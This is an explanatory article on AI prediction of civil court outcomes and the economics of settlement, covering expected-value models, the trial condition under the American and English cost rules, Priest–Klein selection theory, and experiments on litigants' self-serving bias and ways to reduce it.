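# AI prediction of court outcomes and its effect on litigants' optimism and settlement

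## How lawsuits end and what an outcome forecast is

Court outcome prediction is the use of statistical or machine-learning methods to estimate how a pending lawsuit will end. For decades researchers tried it mainly on the United States Supreme Court, but language models that can read whole case files have since made it practical for ordinary civil disputes. Most parties to these disputes never receive a verdict. They bargain, give up or pay, and a forecast is useful to them because what they will pay or accept depends on what they think a court would do.

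A civil case is a non-criminal dispute over money, property or rights. The plaintiff sues the defendant, and the claim is what the plaintiff demands and the legal ground for demanding it. If the case goes through a full trial, a judge or jury hears the evidence and the court gives judgment, a binding decision on who wins and what the loser must pay. The parties can end the case at any point by settling. *Economic Analysis of Litigation and the Legal Process* (Shavell, 2003) defines a settlement as an enforceable agreement in which the plaintiff drops the claim, usually for a payment from the defendant.

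### The ways a case can end

Cases also end before trial without an agreement. A court may dismiss a case because it has no authority over the dispute, or because the complaint describes nothing the law would remedy. The plaintiff may drop the case, which is called voluntary dismissal. A defendant who never responds loses by default judgment. A judge who finds no genuine dispute about the important facts can decide the case from the written filings, by summary judgment.

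Few federal civil cases go to trial. The federal district courts, which are the trial courts of the national system, closed 407,379 civil cases in the year to 30 September 2025, and only 1,681 (0.4%) ended during or after a trial, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts–Civil Cases Terminated, by Nature of Suit and Action Taken*. A catch-all category of personal-injury suits between parties from different states accounted for 162,125 of the closures but only 115 of the trials. Without that category, the share is about 0.6%. It was 1.0% for employment civil-rights suits and 6.2% for patent suits over generic drugs.

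In U.S. district courts, the share of terminated civil cases that reached trial fell from 4.3% in 1990 to 1.4% in 2005 (U.S. Courts, *U.S. District Courts―Civil Cases Terminated, by Action Taken*). A growing caseload explains only part of the fall, since the number of trials also dropped, from 9,263 in 1990 to 1,681 in 2025. In England and Wales, *Civil Justice Statistics Quarterly* (2026) reports 454,000 new County Court claims between October and December 2025. In the same three months, defendants contested 65,000 claims and 13,000 went to trial, so most claims seem to meet no defence.

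The often-repeated figure that 95% of cases settle comes from counting every case that doesn't go to trial as a settlement. Alexander, Dahlberg and Tucker (2024) reject it as litigation lore in *Settlement as Construct*. They trained a language model to read docket sheets, the running logs that courts keep of each case, and applied it to 346,916 federal cases from 2016 and 2017. They left out categories such as bankruptcy and Social Security appeals, where settlement in the usual sense hardly arises. The model found exactly one closing event in 292,911 cases, which ended as follows.

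| How the case ended | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Settlement, with some sign of mutual agreement | 29.5% |
| Voluntary dismissal, with no such sign | 25.9% |
| Other dismissal | 22.7% |
| Transfer to another court | 8.5% |
| Dismissal on the defendant's early motion | 5.8% |
| Summary judgment | 4.1% |
| Default judgment | 2.6% |
| Administrative closing | 0.5% |
| Trial | 0.4% |

The second row is hard to interpret because a plaintiff may withdraw after being paid by the defendant or after giving up, and the docket sheet often looks the same either way. Across the full set of cases, including those with several closing events, about 57% contained a settlement or a voluntary dismissal, and about 30% contained an explicit settlement. Alexander and colleagues lean towards the higher figure as the settlement rate, partly because earlier studies most often report a rate near 67%. The main official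 database adds to the difficulty by giving each case a single closing code, so a case in which one defendant settles and another litigates to judgment appears under only one outcome.

Researchers disagree about the settlement rate partly because they measure different things. *What is the Settlement Rate and Why Should We Care?* (Eisenberg and Lanvers, 2009) examined about 3,300 cases from two federal districts and found different rates depending on whether the aim was a proxy for plaintiffs' success or a count of disputes that ended without a final ruling. The common statement that most lawsuits settle is fair under the second, broader definition, but under the first, settlement is only the most common outcome.

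### What a claim is worth

A party with a settlement offer usually compares it with the expected value of going to trial. To calculate that value, the party subtracts the cost of reaching each possible outcome from its payoff, multiplies each result by the outcome's probability, and adds up the products. *Expected Value of a Lawsuit* (Pandya, 2025), a guide for law students, gives the example of a plaintiff who has a 55% chance of winning $100,000 and would spend $20,000 on a trial either way. A win nets $80,000 and a loss costs $20,000, so going to trial is worth 0.55 × $80,000 − 0.45 × $20,000 = $35,000. The plaintiff therefore does better to accept an offer of $40,000.

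This comparison assumes that the plaintiff is risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about the average result. In Shavell's *Suit and Settlement vs. Trial* (1981), a risk-neutral party is indifferent between $2,500 for certain and a 25% chance of $10,000, while a risk-averse party prefers the certain sum. A risk-averse plaintiff would therefore settle for less than the expected value to avoid the gamble. Risk neutrality reasonably describes an insurer with thousands of similar claims, but it fits an injured person with one claim and few savings much less well. Shavell expects risk aversion to matter most when the sum at issue is large relative to a party's wealth.

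### Why parties who agree can always settle

Suppose a claim has stakes of J = $100,000, the sum the defendant must pay if the plaintiff wins. A trial would cost the plaintiff c_P = $10,000 and the defendant c_D = $20,000. Both sides are risk-neutral and put the plaintiff's chance of winning at 50%.

The plaintiff expects to receive $50,000 at trial and spend $10,000 on costs, so any settlement above $40,000 is better for the plaintiff than a trial. The defendant expects to pay the plaintiff $50,000 and spend $20,000 on costs, so any settlement below $70,000 is better for the defendant. Both are therefore better off settling for any sum between $40,000 and $70,000, which is called the settlement range.

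The 50% does no work in this result. For any probability p on which the two sides agree, the plaintiff's minimum is pJ − c_P and the defendant's maximum is pJ + c_D. When one subtracts the first from the second, pJ drops out and c_P + c_D remains. The range is always exactly as wide as the two trial costs combined, here $30,000, because that is the money the parties keep by staying out of court. With an agreed chance of 80%, the range runs from $70,000 to $100,000; with 20%, from $10,000 to $40,000. A strong claim costs more to settle, but it is no harder to settle. (Below 10% the plaintiff's minimum turns negative, and a plaintiff interested only in money would not go to trial at all.)

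A settlement range makes a deal possible but does not guarantee one. The parties still have to divide the $30,000, which Shavell says depends on their bargaining power and negotiating skill. Either side may lose the deal by demanding too much. Some litigants also want things the calculation leaves out, such as a public finding of fault or a precedent for later cases. With those exceptions, two parties who hold the same view of their chances have no financial reason to go to trial.

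The example follows the American rule, under which each side pays its own costs. The Supreme Court described the rule in *Baker Botts v. ASARCO* (2015), quoted in Mann's *Divided Court rules that “American Rule” bars fees for litigation*: each litigant pays "win or lose, unless a statute or contract provides otherwise". Under the English rule, which Shavell calls the British system, the loser pays both sides' costs.

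The English rule moves the settlement range without changing its width if the parties agree on the plaintiff's chance of winning. In the example, each side now has a 50% chance of paying the whole $30,000 in trial costs, an expected cost of $15,000. The plaintiff's minimum becomes $35,000 and the defendant's maximum $65,000. Both are $5,000 lower than under the American rule because the plaintiff, whose own trial costs are lower, now shares the risk of paying the defendant's. If the agreed chance is above two-thirds, the plaintiff's expected costs are less than the $10,000 they would be under the American rule, and the range is higher under the English rule.

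### What an outcome forecast delivers

This arithmetic requires someone to estimate a probability. An outcome forecast, written q, is a computed probability that a lawsuit, or a ruling within it, will end in a particular way. Some systems also estimate how much a court would award or how long the case would take.

The size of the award can matter as much as the chance of winning. In another of Pandya's examples, the plaintiff has an 80% chance of proving the defendant liable. If the plaintiff does, there is a 55% chance that the jury awards $100,000, a 35% chance of $50,000 and a 10% chance of $500,000. The average award is $122,500, of which $50,000 comes from the unlikely $500,000 verdict. Multiplying that average by 80% and subtracting $10,000 in costs gives a claim worth $88,000. A plaintiff who knew only the 80% and assumed the most likely award, $100,000, would value the claim at $70,000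 after the same costs.

Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, collected 102,721 civil cases from state and federal courts in 12 American states. Each time a party or the court adds a document to a case, their model estimates the probabilities of a plaintiff win, a plaintiff loss and a settlement, using only what is in the record at that point.

In the whole sample, 22% of cases ended in a plaintiff win, 44% in a plaintiff loss and 34% in a settlement. The settlement range depends on the plaintiff's chance of winning if the parties do not settle, so anyone bargaining with these numbers needs the win rate among cases that did not settle, which was one in three. Even that figure is rough, because Lera and colleagues treat dismissals as losses and count a settlement only where the record identifies one, so some private settlements are probably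 counted as losses.

The customers for AI forecasts already make their own by hand. Lera and colleagues list plaintiffs deciding whether to file, defendants weighing offers, lawyers advising on motions, insurers setting money aside for claims, and litigation funders, investors who pay for other people's lawsuits in return for a share of the proceeds. Courts can also use forecasts, since a judge or conciliator can show one to the parties to encourage them to settle.

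Many litigants will be new to seeing their chances expressed as a number. Lawyers often use phrases such as "a pretty good chance", and Pandya warns that two people who both speak of a "serious probability" may have 40% and 75% in mind. On a $100,000 claim, the expected award differs by $35,000 between those two estimates, more than the entire settlement range in the example above.

An outcome forecast predicts what a court will do, including the effects of its mistakes and habits, and either party is free to reject it. Its accuracy depends on whether courts go on to do what it predicted. An AI system that decides cases would instead bind the parties, and should be tested on whether it applies the law correctly to the facts. Lera and colleagues' model uses the presiding judge's past record and the win rates of the law firms on each side. Those inputs make sense in a forecast, but a judge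 should not rely on them, because the result should be the same whichever firm appears. An accurate forecast may therefore give a plaintiff with a just claim only a 30% chance of winning.

If two parties who agree on the plaintiff's chances of winning can always find a payment that suits both, most trials over money must begin with a disagreement, either about those chances or about how to share the savings from avoiding trial. A forecast adds a third estimate to the plaintiff's and the defendant's. It may bring the two sides closer together or give one of them a new reason to hold out, depending on what each believed before, who sees the forecast, and how much each side trusts it.

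## How differing expectations lead to trial

In the early 1970s, economists worked out what happens when two sides put different odds on the same case. *An Economic Analysis of the Courts* (Landes 1974, first published in 1971) covers criminal prosecutions, where the equivalent of a settlement is a guilty plea in return for a lighter sentence. Landes showed that a prosecutor and a defendant who agree on the probability of conviction both gain from such a bargain, unless the defendant likes risk. John Gould and Richard Posner published similar models of civil suits in 1973. The resulting rule, often called the Landes–Posner–Gould condition, remains the simplest account of why a case reaches trial.

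### When no payment suits both sides

Let p_P be the plaintiff's estimate of the probability that the plaintiff wins, and p_D the defendant's estimate of the same event. For risk-neutral parties, the plaintiff's minimum is now p_P·J − c_P and the defendant's maximum is p_D·J + c_D. No payment suits both when the plaintiff's minimum is above the defendant's maximum:

p_P·J − c_P > p_D·J + c_D

Moving the estimates to one side and the costs to the other gives the trial condition:

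(p_P − p_D)·J > c_P + c_D

The left side is the belief gap turned into dollars. The right side is what the two parties would save by settling.

Suppose that in the same $100,000 claim, the plaintiff puts the plaintiff's chance of winning at 75% and the defendant puts it at 35%. The plaintiff expects $75,000 from the court, less $10,000 in costs, so wants at least $65,000 to settle. The defendant expects to pay $35,000 plus $20,000 in costs, so will pay at most $55,000. The 40-point gap between their estimates is worth $40,000, which is more than the $30,000 in costs that a settlement would save, so they go to trial.

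For given costs and stakes, settlement depends only on the difference between the estimates, so parties at 95% and 55% would fail to settle, and so would parties at 45% and 5%. Here, settlement fails when the gap exceeds 30 points, the ratio of $30,000 to $100,000. The gap is negative when each side is more pessimistic about its own case than its opponent is. If the plaintiff put the chance at 35% and the defendant put it at 75%, both would prefer any payment between $25,000 and $95,000 to a trial.

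The condition also implies that larger claims are harder to settle if the gap and the costs stay the same. Parties 40 points apart would go to trial over any sum above $75,000 but could settle a $50,000 claim for between $27,500 and $37,500. In practice, people spend more on larger cases, which encourages settlement. However, Leandra Lederman's finding that United States Tax Court disputes were more likely to go to trial when more money was at stake supports the prediction.

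Kobayashi and Parker (1998), in *Civil Procedure*, call this the prediction failure model, because the parties behave as if they had no room for a deal when they have plenty. They treat the condition as sufficient for trial but not necessary, since parties with a settlement range can still fail to agree on a price within it. Models that use the condition to predict which cases settle have to assume that such parties always agree. Klerman and Lee (2025), in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, a review of the literature, regard that assumption as much less obvious than the condition itself.

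### What changes when the loser pays

Under the English rule, the plaintiff expects to win J with probability p_P and to pay c_P + c_D with probability 1 − p_P. The defendant expects to pay J + c_P + c_D with probability p_D, and nothing otherwise. No settlement is possible when

p_P·J − (1 − p_P)(c_P + c_D) > p_D·(J + c_P + c_D)

which simplifies to

(p_P − p_D)(J + c_P + c_D) > c_P + c_D

The saving on the right is the same as before, but the gap on the left now multiplies a larger sum, because the parties are also fighting over the costs. When both are optimistic, each expects the other to pay for the trial, so a trial looks cheaper to both. In the example, the plaintiff's minimum rises from $65,000 to $67,500 and the defendant's maximum falls from $55,000 to $45,500, so the difference between them grows from $10,000 to $22,000.

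Shavell (1982), in *Suit, Settlement, and Trial*, compared these two rules with two one-sided rules, one that shifts costs only in the plaintiff's favour and one that shifts them only in the defendant's. The same algebra gives a critical gap for each.

| Cost rule | Who pays for the trial | Trial when the belief gap exceeds | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | Each side pays its own costs | (c_P + c_D) / J | 30.0 points |
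| Favouring the plaintiff | As American, but a winning plaintiff recovers costs | (c_P + c_D) / (J + c_P) | 27.3 points |
| Favouring the defendant | As American, but a winning defendant recovers costs | (c_P + c_D) / (J + c_D) | 25.0 points |
| English | The loser pays everything | (c_P + c_D) / (J + c_P + c_D) | 23.1 points |

Parties whose estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning differ by 25 to 30 points would therefore settle under the American rule but go to trial under the English rule. This comparison covers only suits that plaintiffs have already brought. The English rule also discourages weak claims. In the example, the plaintiff's chance of winning must be at least about 23% for a trial to be worthwhile, up from 10% under the American rule.

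Langlais (2008), in *Asymmetric information, self-serving bias and the pretrial negotiation impasse*, reached the same ranking in a different way. In the model, plaintiffs overestimate their chances of winning by differing amounts, and the defendant makes a single offer without knowing how optimistic the plaintiff is. Trials are then least common under the American rule and most common under the English rule. The French rule, which lets the judge shift some costs but not lawyers' fees, falls between them.

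### Why close cases go to trial

The trial condition takes the two estimates as given. In *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, Priest and Klein (1984) asked where the estimates come from and which disputes are likely to produce estimates far enough apart to lead to trial.

Their model places every dispute on a line according to its facts. In a negligence case, the less care the defendant took, the further to the right the case lies. One point on the line is the decision standard. The plaintiff wins every case at or to the right of that point and loses all others, so the true probability of a plaintiff win is either 0 or 1. Both parties know the standard, but neither knows exactly where the case lies.

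Each party estimates the case's position with a random error. The two errors are independent and follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centered on zero. Each party knows the errors' typical size (their standard deviation) and uses it to convert its estimate into a probability that the plaintiff will win. An estimate exactly on the standard is equally likely to be too high or too low, so that party puts the plaintiff's chances at 50%. A party whose estimate is one standard deviation to the left of the standard puts them at 16%. The case goes to trial if the two probabilities satisfy the trial condition.

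The same disagreement about the facts can produce a large or a small belief gap, depending on how near the case is to the standard. Klerman and Lee give two examples in which the defendant's estimate lies one standard deviation to the left of the plaintiff's. If the plaintiff's estimate is on the standard, the plaintiff expects to win with 50% probability and the defendant puts that probability at 16%, a gap of 34 points. If the plaintiff's estimate is two standard deviations to the left of the standard, the probabilities are about 2.2% and 0.1%, a gap of about 2 points. If the critical gap is 30 points, the parties in the first example go to trial and those in the second settle for very little.

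In the running example, the plaintiff's estimate of 75% places the case about 0.67 standard deviations to the right of the standard, and the defendant's estimate of 35% places it about 0.39 to the left. If both parties placed the case two standard deviations further to the right, they would disagree about the facts exactly as much as before, but their estimates would rise to 99.6% and 94.7%. The plaintiff would then want at least about $89,600, the defendant would pay up to about $114,700, and the case should settle.

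Klerman, Lee and Liu (2018), in *Litigation and Selection with Correlated Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, use the example of a driver who is liable if she was going faster than 30 miles per hour when she hit the plaintiff. Each side can judge her speed to within about 5 miles per hour. If she was going 50, the plaintiff may think 55 and the driver 45, but both know that she will lose. If she was going 30, the plaintiff may think 35 and the driver 25, and each expects to win.

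Even the closest cases usually settle in this model. When a case lies exactly on the standard, each side's estimate of the plaintiff's chance of winning is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%. The case goes to trial if the plaintiff's estimate is more than 30 points above the defendant's, which has a probability of 0.7² ÷ 2, or 24.5%. Under the English rule, the critical gap is lower, so the probability is about 30%. The chance of a trial falls quickly, and equally in both directions, as cases move away from the standard.

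That symmetry leads to the model's best-known prediction, that the plaintiffs' win rate at trial approaches 50% as the parties' errors shrink. Smaller errors mean that the band of cases with any real chance of a trial narrows around the legal standard. Disputes may be much more common on one side of the standard than on the other, but this matters less as the band narrows. Suppose that the number of accidents rises with speed, by 4% of its level at the speed limit for each extra mile per hour. If all trials came evenly from cases within 10 miles per hour of the speed limit, plaintiffs would win 60% of them. Within 5 miles per hour they would win 55%, and within 1 mile per hour 51%. The win rate approaches 50% whatever the law requires and however many of the underlying disputes have merit. The number of trials also falls towards zero, so nobody can observe a win rate of exactly 50% at the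 limit the model describes.

Priest and Klein confined this prediction to parties with equal stakes. Suppose the defendant in the example is a doctor who would lose $150,000 from an adverse judgment, counting the damage to her reputation. With her estimate of a 35% chance of losing, she would pay up to $72,500, which is more than the $65,000 the plaintiff wants, so the case settles. Doctors like her go to trial only when they are more confident of winning, so plaintiffs should win fewer than half of the trials. When the plaintiff has more to gain than the defendant has to lose, plaintiffs should win more than half.

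Unequal stakes can lead to trial even when the parties agree on the plaintiff's chances, as Kobayashi and Parker point out. If both sides put those chances at 50%, but a win would also bring the plaintiff $80,000 from similar claims against other people, the plaintiff will want $80,000 to settle and the defendant will pay at most $70,000. A forecast could not help them settle, because they already agree on the odds.

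### How well the predictions have held up

Priest and Klein argued from diagrams and simulations, and no one proved their results until Lee and Klerman in 2016. The proofs confirmed that tried cases are not a random sample of disputes and that the win rate at trial tends to 50% as the parties' errors in predicting the outcome vanish. They did not confirm a looser claim, often attributed to Priest and Klein, that the win rate in real trials will be closer to 50% than it would be if every dispute were tried. Whether it is depends on the mix of disputes and the parties' accuracy.

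Priest and Klein believed that the limit was a good guide to real courts. They counted every untried American case as settled, which gave a settlement rate of 99% and implied that parties were very accurate. Klerman and Lee put the American rate nearer two-thirds and the rate in many other countries at 20% or lower. Priest and Klein also set the critical gap at about one-third, the share of the winnings that American plaintiffs' lawyers commonly charge. But these lawyers take a third whether or not the case settles, so the fee doesn't measure the extra cost of a trial. It also leaves out the defendant's costs. Real parties make larger errors than Priest and Klein supposed.

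The evidence that tried cases differ from settled ones is much better than the evidence that plaintiffs win 50% of trials. Researchers can rarely see how a settled case would have ended at trial, but Klerman and Lee describe several studies that come close. David Studdert and Michelle Mello asked experts to review the files of medical malpractice claims. Claims in which the experts found a medical error went to trial 10% of the time, compared with 23% for the rest. In a study of thirteenth-century private prosecutions, Klerman used a period when judges began taking jury verdicts even in cases that had settled. The share of defendants found guilty differed by 45 percentage points between settled and unsettled cases. One study found evidence against such a difference, because in confidential records from New York City the average settlement was almost the same as the average trial award multiplied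 by the plaintiffs' chance of winning.

Most studies of trial win rates find that they are not 50%. In *The Selection Hypothesis and the Relationship between Trial and Plaintiff Victory* (1995), Joel Waldfogel tested the 50% prediction more carefully by comparing types of case and judges with different trial rates. Plaintiffs won close to half of trials where about a tenth of cases were tried, but win rates were far from 50% where trials were common. One would expect this pattern if a low trial rate is a sign that the parties predict outcomes accurately. The prediction about unequal stakes has weaker support. Daniel Kessler and colleagues found that the plaintiff win rate was 3.8% lower where defendants had more to lose, but the difference was of only borderline statistical significance.

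A more basic objection came from models in which one side has private information. Suppose the defendant knows how strong the case is, and the plaintiff, who doesn't, makes a single settlement offer. Defendants who expect to lose accept it and those who expect to win refuse, so plaintiffs lose most trials. Steven Shavell showed in 1996 that in such a model "any frequency of plaintiff victory at trial is possible". The cases that reach trial are still a selected group, but they favour the informed party instead of being close.

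Real disputes seldom involve one party who knows everything and another who knows nothing. Klerman and colleagues therefore built a model in which both sides have imperfect but overlapping information and bargain under specified rules. Close cases still tended to go to trial in most versions of the model, but the win rate depended on who made the offer. A plaintiff who can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer settles nearly all the cases he would probably lose and those he is almost sure to win, and takes the moderately favourable ones to court. He therefore wins more than half of his trials, as does a defendant who can make such an offer.

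Priest and Klein also concluded that nothing about the law or the quality of claims can be inferred from win rates, because selection would cancel out any change. Klerman and Lee (2014), in *Inferences from Litigated Cases*, reply that selection is only partial, so a change in the law should still show up in the win rate. Peter Siegelman and John Donohue found evidence for this in employment discrimination suits. Plaintiffs won less often in suits from recessions, when people who cannot find other work are more likely to bring weak claims. Gelbach (2016) considers Klerman and Lee too optimistic and argues that any win rate is possible even when both sides are highly and equally accurate.

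The dispute matters for outcome forecasts because they are usually based on past judgments. If the malpractice claims Studdert and Mello studied are typical, a forecaster who learned only from trials would see too few strong claims and underrate new ones.

The case-by-case forecasts of Lera and colleagues show more directly how uncertainty relates to settlement. Settlement was most frequent among cases of intermediate predictability. The least predictable cases settled less often, as Priest and Klein would expect. The most predictable cases also settled less often, but this is probably not a serious problem for the theory. Priest and Klein assume that every plaintiff would go to trial if necessary, whereas a real plaintiff with a hopeless claim may get nothing and see the case dismissed. Settlement is also one of the outcomes the model predicts, so cases with a confident forecast of a loss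 will, almost by definition, rarely settle.

### Random error and systematic bias

A belief gap of 40 points can arise in two ways. Suppose the plaintiff's true chance of winning is 55%, but the plaintiff estimates it at 75% and the defendant at 35%. In Priest and Klein's model, this happens by chance. Each side is as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic, so for every pair of parties with this gap, another pair errs in the opposite direction and settles easily. The average belief gap across all disputes is therefore zero.

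If the parties have a self-serving bias, their errors do not average out. In experiments, people given the role of plaintiff read a case file as more favourable to the plaintiff than people given the role of defendant did. Seabury and Talley (2003), in *Private Information, Self-Serving Biases, and Optimal Settlement Mechanisms*, express the perceived gain from settling as the trial costs saved minus the two sides' biases, measured in dollars. In the example, it is $30,000 − ($20,000 + $20,000) = −$10,000. Settling would save the parties $30,000, but they perceive it as a loss of $10,000.

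Bias can also change which cases go to trial. In Langlais's model, bias multiplies the true probability, so strong claims produce larger gaps between the two sides' estimates. Suppose plaintiffs overstate the true chance by a fifth and defendants understate it by a fifth. If the true chance is 20%, the estimates are 24% and 16%, and the case settles easily. At 50% they are 60% and 40%, and the case still settles. At 80% they are 96% and 64%, a gap of 32 points, and the case goes to trial. In this example, the cases tried are therefore the strong ones rather than the close ones. Other forms of bias would produce other patterns, and the theory gives no basis for choosing among them.

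The two sources of disagreement respond differently to information. Random errors shrink as evidence accumulates. A party who averages four equally good and independent pieces of evidence will typically have half the error of a party who has only one. In Priest and Klein's model, halving the errors roughly halves the number of trials once errors are small, because fewer cases are close enough to the standard for the parties to end up on opposite sides of it. A case exactly on the standard is as likely to go to trial as before, because the parties are also more confident in their more accurate estimates.

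More evidence may not correct a party's bias, because a biased party can read the new material as selectively as the old. Even unbiased parties do not always move closer to agreement when they learn more. The federal rules on discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence that the other requests, rest partly on the idea that better-informed parties will settle. Kobayashi and Parker note that discovery can instead reduce settlement by making parties more optimistic, for example when a plaintiff resigned to a small payment finds a damaging memo. A defendant who already knew about the memo would then offer more, but one who thinks it harmless would not.

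Seabury and Talley tested whether optimism or private information better explains real trials. They studied California's 1975 cap on malpractice damages for pain and suffering and other non-economic harm, because the two explanations imply different changes in plaintiffs' win rates after such a cap. They used jury trials from 1960 to 1999 to compare malpractice cases in San Francisco with other cases there and with cases in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. The changes in win rates fit optimism better than private information. Seabury and Talley called the results preliminary, and their test does not try to separate bias from the random errors that Priest and Klein describe.

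### Whether equally informed parties can disagree

Keith Hylton, a law professor at Boston University, has questioned whether the belief gap should exist. According to *Glass half full?* (2024), a Research Features summary of his work, two parties with the same information should make the same prediction. If a plaintiff puts their own chance of winning at 75% and an equally informed defendant puts it at 25%, the difference must have a psychological cause.

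Hylton's own model focuses on attitudes to risk. It draws on prospect theory, the psychological theory that people avoid risk when they stand to gain and seek it when they stand to lose. The plaintiff chooses between a certain payment and a gamble on a larger one, while the defendant chooses between a certain loss and a gamble on a larger loss, and may prefer the gamble. In this model, equally informed parties always settle unless at least one is risk-seeking, much as Landes had found for plea bargains.

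Risk-seeking would have to be strong to explain a trial between parties who agree on the plaintiff's chances. Suppose both put them at 50%, and a risk-neutral plaintiff would accept $40,000. A defendant who refused would be choosing an even chance of paying $120,000 or $20,000, including trial costs, over paying $40,000 for certain, and few defendants would do that. But if the plaintiff's estimate is 65% and the defendant's is 40%, the plaintiff wants $55,000 and a risk-neutral defendant would pay up to $60,000, so a mild taste for gambling is enough to prevent a deal. Risk-seeking therefore seems more likely to push cases that are close to settling into trial than to cause trials without disagreement.

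Hylton's objection does not affect the trial condition, which holds whatever causes the gap, but it does challenge the idea that gaps come from honest error. Priest and Klein can answer that their parties are not equally informed, because each has seen different evidence or judged it with a different error. A critic could reply that a plaintiff who hears a low offer from a well-advised defendant has some reason to lower her estimate, and that the defendant has a reason to raise his when she turns it down. Priest and Klein ignore this learning. Klerman and colleagues allow for it by letting each party draw sophisticated inferences from what it has seen and from disputes in general, and close cases still tend to go to trial. An offer is only weak evidence of what the other side believes, because a confident party and a bluffing one can make the same offer. Some trials can therefore happen between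 reasonable people. Hylton's objection is stronger when parties have shared all their evidence and still disagree by 40 percentage points, because bias is then the likely explanation.

The effect of an accurate forecast depends on which explanation is right. If the parties are apart because of random error in their predictions, the forecast gives both a better estimate. If the defendant simply prefers to gamble, the case will go to trial even if both sides fully accept the forecast.

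Under certain assumptions about risk, Hylton's model yields a plaintiff win rate of exactly 50%. A rate near 50% is therefore not by itself evidence that cases were close and the parties' errors were small, which also weakens one argument for Priest and Klein's model.

### When optimism raises the cost of trial

The trial condition treats the trial costs c_P and c_D as fixed. Depoorter and De Mot (2022), in *Optimism & Expenditures*, drop this assumption. A party who expects more from a trial has a reason to spend more on it, and the other side responds. Settling saves the trial costs, so higher spending widens the settlement range while optimism itself narrows it. Either effect can be larger, so optimism can widen the range overall, contrary to the usual view.

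In their model, spending affects who wins, and the plaintiff overestimates the size of the award. The case's underlying merit is the plaintiff's chance of winning if both sides spend the same amount. In the simplest version, doubling one side's spending doubles its weight in the result. The example here uses that version, with a true award of $100,000.

If the merit is 10% and the plaintiff estimates the award accurately, each side spends $9,000 and the settlement range is $18,000 wide. If she expects $150,000 instead, she spends about $18,400 and the defendant about $12,200, and her higher spending raises her chance of winning to about 14%. Her overestimate alone would narrow the range by about $7,100, but the parties' total spending rises by about $12,600, so the range widens to roughly $23,500. With a merit of 50%, the range shrinks from $50,000 to $30,000, because total spending rises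 only from $50,000 to $60,000 while the overestimate narrows the range by $30,000.

The calculation assumes that the plaintiff can commit that much money and that the defendant anticipates it. Many plaintiffs cannot, and a lawyer paid by a share of the winnings may not want to. The trial condition still holds if its costs are what the parties would actually spend given their beliefs, but less optimism does not necessarily lead to more settlement. If a forecast brought the plaintiff with the weak claim back to expecting $100,000, the settlement range would shrink by about $5,500, although a trial would cost the two sides about $12,600 less.

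## Why litigants overrate their chances

Random error and self-serving bias can each leave two sides' estimates 40 points apart. In real disputes it is usually hard to tell which is at work, because the two sides have usually seen different evidence. Loewenstein, Issacharoff and colleagues avoided this problem in *Self-Serving Assessments of Fairness and Pretrial Bargaining* (1993) by giving both sides of a mock lawsuit the same case file and choosing at random who would be the plaintiff. The two sides still disagreed, and each side's estimates favoured its own case.

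### One case file, two predictions

*Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, a set of lecture notes (Autor, 2006), describes the procedure used in a series of bargaining experiments. Two students read the same 27 pages of testimony about a real accident in Texas, one as a motorcyclist suing for $100,000 and the other as the car driver being sued. Both know that the other has the same file and that a judge has already ruled on the case. Before they bargain, each writes down what a neutral third party would think is a fair settlement and guesses the judge's award. A guess within $5,000 earns a dollar.

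The pair then has six rounds of five minutes to settle. In each round both submit a sealed bid, and the case settles at the midpoint if the bids overlap. If they don't, each side pays $5,000 in legal fees to go on to the next round. If all six rounds fail, the judge's award of $30,560 applies, and each side has spent $25,000 on fees. Each $10,000 in the case is worth one dollar to the students.

Across these experiments, the plaintiffs' guesses at the award averaged almost twice the defendants' (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997, *Creating Convergence*). Pairs whose guesses were further apart were much more likely to fail to settle. In the 1997 experiment, the average gap was $6,562 among the 39 pairs that settled and $41,800 among the 10 that did not.

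Among pairs who bargained without help, the average gap was $21,783. On a $100,000 claim, that is equivalent to a belief gap of about 22 points. The critical gap in the running example is 30 points, so the average pair could still settle. But a bias of this size widens every pair's gap, which pushes more pairs above 30 points.

It is still slightly puzzling that these pairs failed to settle. Settling in the first round would have saved a pair $50,000 in fees, more than the $41,800 that separated the average failed pair, so the trial condition implies that most of them should have settled. One likely reason is that settling saves less as the pair spends more on fees. By the sixth round it saves nothing, so even a small gap can block a settlement. Loewenstein and colleagues also suggested that the students seemed to care more about getting what they thought was fair than about maximizing their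 expected payoff, and that their ideas of fairness were biased too.

Bias and failure to settle might be linked only because combative students both overrate their case and refuse to compromise. In a 1995 experiment, the same four researchers therefore varied when the students learned their roles. One group learned them before reading the file and making their guesses, and the other learned them afterward, just before bargaining. Babcock and colleagues report that the second group showed no self-serving bias and settled more effectively. Combative people were equally likely to land in either group, so the difference must come from reading the file as a partisan. Autor adds that the timing of the roles no longer seems to affect settlement once one controls for the students' perceptions, which suggests that roles block settlements mainly by changing beliefs.

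Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, attribute litigants' overoptimism to selective evaluation of information. Engel and Glöckner (2014), in *Role-Induced Bias in Court*, reach a similar view from experiments with mock prosecutors and defense lawyers. They point to coherence effects, in which people facing conflicting evidence settle on one consistent story and then give more weight to whatever fits it. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, found in simulated strike negotiations that bargainers better remembered the facts that favored them, and that more background information made the bias worse.

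Spamann notes in *Extension* (2020) that Hippel and Hoeppner replicated the basic result in 2019. He also randomly assigned his own law students to one side of a legal argument, and they made biased predictions within 40 minutes of learning their side.

### Which remedies narrowed the gap

Warning people about the bias does not reduce it. Babcock and Loewenstein told disputants about the bias, but neither the bias nor the settlement rate changed. The disputants expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think that they themselves were immune. Spamann's reminder to students that prediction requires a more neutral perspective than advocacy also had no effect. Engel and Glöckner's participants remained biased even when they had stopped acting in their role and expected a substantial payment for an accurate prediction.

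Babcock and colleagues had more success with a writing task. They ran the motorcycle case with 98 MBA students, whose results counted towards their grades. After learning their roles and reading the file, half the students read a short note explaining that disputants often overlook the weaknesses in their own case and are then surprised by the judge's ruling. The note asked them to list those weaknesses.

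| | No intervention (26 pairs) | Listed own weaknesses (23 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that settled | 65% | 96% |
| Average rounds to settle | 4.08 | 2.39 |
| Average legal fees per pair | $27,308 | $13,478 |
| Average gap between guesses at the award | $21,783 | $4,676 |

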